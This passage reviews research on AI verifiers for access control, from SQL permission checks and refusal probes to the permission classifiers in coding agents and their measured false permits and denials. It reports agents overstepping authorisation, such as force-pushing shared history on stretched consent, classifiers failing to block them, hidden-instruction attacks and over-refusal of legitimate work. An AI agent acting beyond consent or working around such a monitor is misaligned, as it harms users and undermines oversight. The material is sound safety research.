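*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in guard models, which check prompts and replies for harmful content. It distinguishes under-enforcement, where the reasoning identifies a risk but the verdict is "safe", from over-enforcement, where the reasoning indicates that the content is acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". In access control, these would lead to false permits and false denials. Both mismatches occurred in a guard model trained to give reasons before its verdict. Further training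 to make verdicts match the reasoning reduced both, but the resulting model was only slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model of similar size. Its average F1 on harmful prompts was 81.6, compared with 80.8.

With SQL, a program can catch some of these contradictions. Before deciding, Klisura and colleagues' verifier lists the columns a query uses, so a program could compare that list with the grants and override an inconsistent verdict. But such a program could also extract the columns from the query instead of relying on the verifier's list.

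Fei and colleagues describe a similar failure in the SQL model Arctic-R1-7B. They say the model often reached the right decision in its reasoning but then wrote a forbidden query. They call this a "refusal cliff", a term that Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*.

Yin and colleagues measured something more specific than a contradiction in the text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model will refuse. If **h** is the vector of activations at some point in the text, the refusal score there is

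**σ(Wᵀh + b)**

where W and b are learned from examples and σ converts the result into a probability. When poorly aligned models received harmful prompts, the score rose as they reasoned, levelled off, and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

The researchers traced the drop to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the attacks' success rate to below 10%. This is good evidence that something suppressed a refusal the models were otherwise likely to give.

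The example Fei and colleagues give doesn't show this. A user asks the model to find certain audit records whose deadline has passed and mark them as overdue. The model restates the conditions and drafts a query that finds the records. It then notes that changing their status requires an update, but its final answer is another query that only reads them.

Fei and colleagues say that the model should have refused because the user's role did not allow the update, but the printed reasoning never mentions the role, its permissions or a possible refusal. It shows only that the model knew it needed an update and didn't write one, which could be an ordinary mistake. The case would count as a refusal cliff, even in a loose sense, only if the model had recognised in its reasoning that the request was forbidden.

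Fei and colleagues don't count how often the model's reasoning reached the decision to refuse, and readers can't infer it from the violation rate. Arctic broke the policy on 65.1% of BIRD requests, almost exactly the share that the policy forbids, and a model that ignored permissions would get about the same result.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a useful count of mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answers. An automatic classifier examined 100 replies a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to harmful requests. It found five with safe reasoning and an unsafe answer, and human reviewers agreed on four. It also found 13 with unsafe reasoning and a safe answer, and the reviewers agreed on 11. The sample is small and doesn't involve permissions, but the same procedure would work on Arctic's replies.

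*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers a more detailed test. The researchers kept the first part of a model's reasoning, had the model write the rest ten times, and recorded how often it refused. They repeated this with one more sentence kept each time, to find where in the reasoning the decision formed. For Arctic, this test could show whether sentences about permissions affected the final answer.

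When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more harmful requests. Doing the same for access decisions might make them less accurate, since Klisura and colleagues' pipeline did worse without written reasoning. A model may recognise a harmful request immediately, but it usually has to work out which columns a query reads.

### A permitted query for a forbidden request

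The verifier in Klisura and colleagues' pipeline doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't tell whether the query answers it. Suppose the clerk can also read each employee's grade and asks, "Who are our ten best-paid people?" A generator that knows the clerk's permissions might avoid salary and write:

```
SELECT name FROM employee ORDER BY grade DESC LIMIT 10;
```

Every column in the query is open, so the verifier should permit it. But the question was about pay, and the clerk may now mistake the ten highest-graded employees for the ten best paid. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, the missing information could be something the user said earlier, and a verifier without it might misjudge what the user consented to.

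Queries like this made up about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on Fei and colleagues' BIRD set. The table gives fuller results from their test of hiding closed columns from the model, as average counts per run of 1,534 requests, first with the full schema and then with only the permitted columns. It omits the few violations that used nonexistent columns.

| Model | Violations using a closed column | Violations using only open columns | Violations with a correct result |
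|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-R1-7B | 589 → 236 | 402 → 597 | 494 → 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 → 23 | 481 → 426 | 155 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 516 → 247 | 337 → 380 | 300 → 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 495 → 245 | 269 → 360 | 329 → 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 → 144 | 126 → 266 | 43 → 30 |

Hiding columns lowered the total number of violations for every model except GPT-5-mini, whose total more than doubled. For all five models, fewer violations returned the correct result, so hiding columns probably reduced how much restricted information the queries revealed. But for four of the five, it increased the number of violations that a query check would miss.

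With closed columns hidden, GPT-5-mini mostly replaced refusals with wrong answers. Of its 410 violations, 380 returned an incorrect result, about a quarter of all requests. A system that hides columns from this model therefore needs a way to recognise when the remaining columns can't answer the question.

GPT-5-mini used real hidden columns in 144 queries per run but never a nonexistent one, which is also odd because guessed names should sometimes have been wrong. BIRD's public databases may have been in its training data, or other parts of the prompt may have revealed the names. If so, hiding columns might work differently on a company's private database.

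More capable models may not solve the problem of missing information. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested whether over 30 models refuse to answer when the documents they receive are flawed or insufficient. Neither larger model size nor longer reasoning improved performance, although the researchers conclude that training can.

A generator that receives the full schema but not the policy avoids part of the problem. Its input doesn't show that salary is closed, so nothing prompts it to use grade instead. It writes the obvious query with salary in it, which the verifier can then refuse. Klisura and colleagues' design has this advantage, but the same generator also can't look for a permitted query that would answer the question properly.

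The published figures give only a rough idea of how much this helps. GPT-5-mini, which had the policy, answered about 13% of forbidden BIRD requests using only open columns. In Klisura and colleagues' zero-shot pipeline, GPT-4o-mini let through about 5% of forbidden BIRD requests for any reason. But the two studies used different roles, and the verifier may have mistakenly refused some compliant queries, which would count as correct refusals if the request was forbidden.

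A generator without the policy can still choose the wrong column by accident. Arctic refused almost nothing, as if it had no policy, yet 40% of its violations with the full schema used only open columns. Some were probably attempts to avoid closed columns, while others were ordinary SQL mistakes. Fei and colleagues also ran every model without roles to measure its normal accuracy. Checking those queries against each role's permissions would show how often a generator without the policy produces a permitted query for a forbidden request.

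Also giving the verifier the question might help it distinguish grade from pay. But it would then have to work out what the user meant in addition to comparing columns, and the pipeline was supposed to keep that harder task out of verification.

### Inferring closed data from open data

Sometimes the query answers the question, uses only open columns and still reveals what the policy was meant to hide. The earlier example of working out a closed salary from open columns looks like this in SQL:

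```
SELECT name, hourly_wage * hours_worked AS pay
FROM employee;
```

A rule check would permit this query, and so should a verifier that follows its instructions. Fei and colleagues point out that preventing this requires a policy that goes beyond ordinary role-based access control and restricts what users can infer.

A model verifier, unlike a simple comparison of columns, might recognise that this calculation gives an employee's pay. But under the labels in both text-to-SQL studies, refusing the query would count as a false denial, so a verifier that protected the salaries would score lower than one that revealed them.

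Information can also leak through several queries, even if each one is harmless. Suppose a company lets managers see average salaries but not individual ones. A department of five has an average salary of 52,000. One person leaves, and the average falls to 50,000. If the other salaries haven't changed, the person who left earned (5 × 52,000) − (4 × 50,000) = 60,000. A verifier that judges one query at a time can't detect this, because it would need a record of earlier answers.

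### When the verdict is unreadable

A verifier may also fail to give a usable verdict, for example because its reply is cut off or ends with "probably allowed" instead of the required phrase. The system then needs a default, which is either to refuse the request (failing closed), as Klisura and colleagues' pipeline does, or to permit it (failing open).

Suppose a share *u* of verdicts is unreadable, regardless of whether the request is forbidden. Among readable verdicts, let *m* be the false-permit rate and *f* the false-denial rate. If the system fails closed, the overall rates are:

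- **false-permit rate = (1 − u)m**
- **false-denial rate = f + u(1 − f)**

Suppose 5% of a verifier's verdicts are unreadable, and among the readable ones it wrongly approves 14% of forbidden requests (*m*) and wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate ones (*f*). If the system blocks requests with unreadable verdicts, it lets through 13.3% of forbidden requests and blocks 14.5% of legitimate ones. If it allows those requests instead, it lets through 18.3% and blocks 9.5%.

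Failing closed blocks more legitimate requests per leak prevented when the policy forbids a smaller share of requests. If the policy forbids half of them, failing closed instead of open blocks one legitimate request for every leak it prevents. If the policy forbids one in ten, failing closed blocks nine for every leak. This may still be worth it where leaks are serious, but frequent formatting errors would make the system frustrating to use.

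Failing closed can also hide a broken verifier. If a verifier never gave a readable verdict, the system would refuse every request and its refusal recall would be 100%. Users of Klisura and colleagues' pipeline may not notice the fault either, because they get the same refusal phrase whether they lack permission or the verdict was unreadable. They might ask an administrator for access they already have. A system can avoid this confusion by logging unreadable verdicts separately and giving users a different message when they occur.

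When a verdict is unreadable, the pipeline can ask the verifier again before refusing. If 5% of verdicts are unreadable purely by chance, one retry reduces this to 0.25%. A retry helps less if the request itself is the cause, for example when a query is so long that the verifier runs out of space before reaching a verdict.

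## Checking denials and checking permits in coding agents

The database studies give the verifier a written list of permissions. Coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer, often have no such list. A programmer who types "clean up old branches" wants the agent to delete some old lines of work from a project, but may not have thought about whether that includes the copies on a server shared with colleagues. With no GRANT statement to check, a verifier has to infer the permission from what the user said.

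Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents in which a second model makes access decisions. Both companies have published error rates, and outside researchers have tested Anthropic's system. Unlike the database studies, these products also provide data on a verifier that re-examines denials.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for approval before every file change and every command. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), auto mode arrived in March 2026 on Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

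Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the action is on an allowlist, it runs immediately. The allowlists cover tools that only read or search, and other routine steps of programming.
3. Otherwise, a classifier model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. It answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
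4. If this fast filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
5. If the filter does flag it, the classifier gets the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning before a verdict.
6. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.

The prompt contains more than twenty rules on what to block, such as destroying data or weakening security, and a few exceptions. It also requires the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to interpret "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

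The classifier as a whole checks permits, because it reviews only actions the agent has already decided to take. Its second stage checks denials, because it receives only actions the fast filter would block.

### What the second stage changes

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The first has 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second has 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help. The third has 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. All figures in this table are Anthropic's own.

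| | False denials, real actions | False permits, overeager actions | False permits, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage checks only denials, it can only reduce false denials and increase false permits, and it did both. It overturned about 95% of the wrong denials, but also about 11% of the correct ones on the overeager set and 4% on the synthetic set.

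Refusal precision depends on how many actions are dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and that the overeager set is typical of the dangerous ones. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous:

| | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Refusal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | about 8,490 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 400 | 17% |

The second stage makes refusals about 16 times as precise. Five out of six are still wrong, even though the false-denial rate is 0.4%. Precision with both stages would be 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

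On these assumptions, the second stage unblocks about 780 legitimate actions for each extra dangerous one it lets through. By the comparison used for the database pipelines, it is worth having unless a false permit is more than 780 times as bad as a false denial. Losing a production database could easily be that much worse than a short delay. But users would probably turn off a filter that blocks one legitimate action in twelve.

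The false-permit rates on overeager actions are uncertain. A rate of 17% on 52 cases is about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, which could make the 6.6% too low. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

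### Stretched consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The request was related to that action but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next.

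Unlike the SQL verifiers, which misread queries or written rules, the classifier correctly identifies what the action does, but no written rule defines how far the user's consent extends. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a benchmark that can test separately for the mistake of judging an action only by how dangerous it looks. The benchmark keeps the request, the policy and the effect of the action the same across four contexts and changes only the evidence of permission. In one context, the user might have an active grant, while in another a colleague might have handed the task over. A verifier that makes this mistake would give the same verdict in all four contexts, and would be wrong in either the permitted ones or the forbidden ones.

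The classifier's input also affects how it judges consent. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's actions, and also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier. Including both made the classifier worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest false permits, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Klisura and colleagues could leave the user's question out of their verifier's prompt because the policy was written down elsewhere, whereas in auto mode the user's messages are a large part of the policy.

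Some false denials come from missing configuration rather than ambiguous language. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working in. Help Net Security notes that the classifier may therefore block routine actions, such as saving files to the company's own storage. An administrator can prevent this by listing the company's servers as trusted.

### When a blocked agent can try again

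In Klisura and colleagues' pipeline, a wrongly refused user gets a fixed phrase and no answer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent learns why its action was blocked and can try something else. Anthropic says a false denial usually leads to one retry, after which the agent often finds another way to finish the task. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Without retries, even a 0.4% false-denial rate would be disruptive. If errors are independent, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one false denial. The fast filter also couldn't work alone, because at its 8.5% rate an agent doing only legitimate work would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

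False denials do less harm when the agent can retry, which also justifies a stricter verifier. However, a retry helps only if there is another acceptable way to do the task. If the user did want the agent to overwrite shared history, a safer alternative won't do what they asked, and someone has to confirm the original action.

Retries help less in unattended runs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that unattended runs on Anthropic's servers normally use auto mode. If such a run reaches the limit on denials, it waits until someone opens the session and answers, so a few false denials in the evening could stop work for the whole night.

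### Human reviewers and the classifier

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve", so its error rates should be compared with that person's. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% but added that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Measuring how carefully people review requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

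Anthropic ran an experiment that provides this. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two refused, which is enough to work out the rest:

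| | Classifier blocked | Classifier permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and the testers missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 116 for the classifier alone, so adding the testers would have prevented only six more false permits. They would have added little because they refused too few commands, not because they made the same mistakes as the classifier. The correlation between their errors and the classifier's is only about 0.09, much lower than the correlations between language models described earlier.

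Fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The experiment also covers only dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe ones the testers refused, so we can't tell whether the testers or the classifier would block more legitimate work.

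Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

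The August article includes two outside tests that Anthropic commissioned. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, created synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could mislead the agent. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The software developer Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation of the claim about hidden instructions.

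Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful review. In its first article, it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action properly, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

The first independent test produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode on simulated systems and judged each of the agent's 253 attempts to change something.

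A typical prompt asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The system contains one matching job and others with similar names, some of them owned by colleagues. A fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and environment determines which jobs the agent may cancel. Another language model checked each action against this rule, and a human who rechecked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

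| Actions counted | False permits | False denials | Refusal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 27 of 49 (55%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 27 of 49 (55%) |

Precision is more than three times the 17% estimated from Anthropic's figures, even though both error rates are far worse. It is higher because 56% of the actions here are forbidden, instead of one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.1%. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of forbidden actions, is 0.50 over all 253 actions, no better than permitting everything.

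Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the choice of cases and don't regard the results as contradictory. Anthropic's 10,000 actions were ordinary work, and most of them probably raised no question of consent. In the stress test, permitted and forbidden targets are close to each other and the instructions are often vague. The test therefore concentrates on the kind of mistake to which Anthropic traced most of its misses.

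The count also includes 93 actions of types that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Of these, 51 were forbidden, and all 51 counted as false permits. The false-permit rate is still 70.3% without them, so they explain only a small part of the difference.

Missing information probably matters more. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, so its input may identify the job the agent is trying to cancel but not the job's owner. Checking ownership would require information about the system that Anthropic withholds to protect the classifier from manipulation. Without it, the classifier can still rate how risky an action seems, and the results fit this. When the task moved from a low-impact environment to a high-impact one, the classifier became stricter with both permitted and forbidden actions, so false permits fell from 88% to 75% but false denials rose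 from 9% to 35%.

Some disagreement may come from the definition of permission, but this is unlikely to be a major cause because the vagueness of the prompts had no clear effect on the error rates. In the vaguest prompts, the user says only that a job "could use attention", and the benchmark counts cancelling it as authorised. A classifier that treats "can we fix this?" as a question might reasonably block the cancellation.

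The test covers one agent model, one run per prompt and the classifier as it was in April 2026. Agents sometimes retried a blocked restart, and each blocked retry counted as another false denial. The agent safely completed slightly more tasks with auto mode (32.8%) than without any permission system (29.7%).

### Judging an action by its effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shall We Approve?* that text-based checks are limited more by missing information than by leniency. The same clean-up command might delete temporary files or source code, depending on how the project is set up.

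The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records the effects. A verifier receives the user's request and a short report of these effects. If the verifier approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers tested this on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless effects. The table shows how one verifier model performed when given different information.

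| Information given to the verifier | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the copy | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects made the system safer but didn't help legitimate work, while observing them reduced both kinds of error. This is a much better tradeoff than the one between auto mode's two stages, although these tasks were built so that the text alone couldn't distinguish the twins. Caper can't undo an effect that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to another server, so the researchers disabled the network. The model must also still judge whether the user consented to the observed effect.

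Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode, but with a different agent model and with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so their results don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 programming tasks with a possible harmful outcome, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval system. Safe completions were also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%. Part of that difference may come from the surrounding software, because the test without approval didn't run inside Claude Code. When the researchers replaced only Claude Code's approval step with their own, harm fell to 10.0% and safe completions rose to 45.5%.

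### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox with fixed limits on file changes and network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to do something outside it, it asks for permission, and in auto-review mode a second model reviews the request instead of the user.

This also checks denials, but here a fixed rule makes the first decision. The sandbox blocks everything beyond its boundary, and the reviewer decides which blocks to lift. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, stresses that the reviewer doesn't enlarge the sandbox. The reviewer also can't stop a harmful action that the sandbox already allows.

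Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, but the agent found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

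With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. The sandbox alone would have blocked 7.2% of all actions, and the reviewer cut this to 0.07%, or seven denials. The choice of denominator makes a large difference here too, since those seven denials are 1% of the reviewed requests.

The researchers also report a 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved. If the users were right every time, the false-denial rate is 0.9%. But the 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so user approval is a weak standard, and some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals.

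OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetic cases of dangerous actions. It refused 90.3% of those involving overeager behaviour, 99.3% of those involving hidden malicious instructions, and 96.1% in a harder set that tested whether it would stop any action in a sequence. Its false-permit rates were therefore 9.7%, 0.7% and 3.9%. If one reviewed request in 100 were an overeager action, about half of the reviewer's denials would be right. If it were one in 1,000, about 9% would be.

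These figures all come from OpenAI, and there is no independent test of auto-review comparable to the one by Ji and colleagues. Comparing the 9.7% with Anthropic's 17% doesn't show which product is safer, because the first comes from synthetic cases and the second from 52 real ones, and because only requests that leave the sandbox reach OpenAI's reviewer.

The two companies also differ in what they show the verifier. OpenAI gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, and lets it look up missing facts with read-only checks. Those checks could help with a question like who owns a cluster job. OpenAI's approach may also expose the reviewer to more misleading text, which is the reason Anthropic gives for withholding the same material. Neither company shows its verifier the agent's hidden reasoning.

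When Codex denies an action, the agent may continue only with a substantially safer alternative. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials so that the agent doesn't treat a missing verdict as evidence of danger.

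OpenAI (2026) reports that it combines the reviewer with fixed rules when its own staff use Codex. The rules allow common harmless commands, block certain websites and restrict which settings employees can change. The reviewer handles what these rules leave open, and may approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

### When users disagree about the right answer

All these error rates depend on each request having a correct answer. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, studied how often people agree on one. They asked smartphone users whether apps should have access to things like their location, contacts or camera, and collected 14,682 decisions. The data also include 307 statements, each describing a user's privacy preferences in that user's own words.

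The researchers could define an expected answer for only 12 of the 111 tasks. Six of these involved requests essential to something the user wanted to do, such as using the camera to take a picture, and the other six involved clearly unnecessary requests. The remaining 99 tasks, which account for 87% of the decisions, depend on personal preference or give too little context to determine an answer.

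Language models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of tasks. Their agreement with individual users varied much more and was as low as 27% for some. A system that usually matches the majority could therefore still be wrong most of the time for a particular user.

Adding a user's privacy statement to the prompt raised agreement for some users, in some cases to 100%, and lowered it for others. People don't always follow their own stated preferences, and the statements were often incomplete. Following the statements closely could also make decisions less safe, because users tend to grant more access than an app needs.

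When a user and the personalised model disagreed, the researchers showed the user the model's decision and reasons. Users then preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. If a model disagreed with users on 20% of requests, its measured error rate would be 20%, but by the users' later judgment it would be about 10%. The later judgment is also imperfect, since a well-written explanation may persuade people even when it is wrong.

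Groschupp and colleagues suggest that the system act alone when the model's confidence is high and ask the user when it is low. They estimate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A coding agent would then ask before cleaning up shared branches, but not before every command. With fewer prompts, people might read each one more carefully than the testers did.
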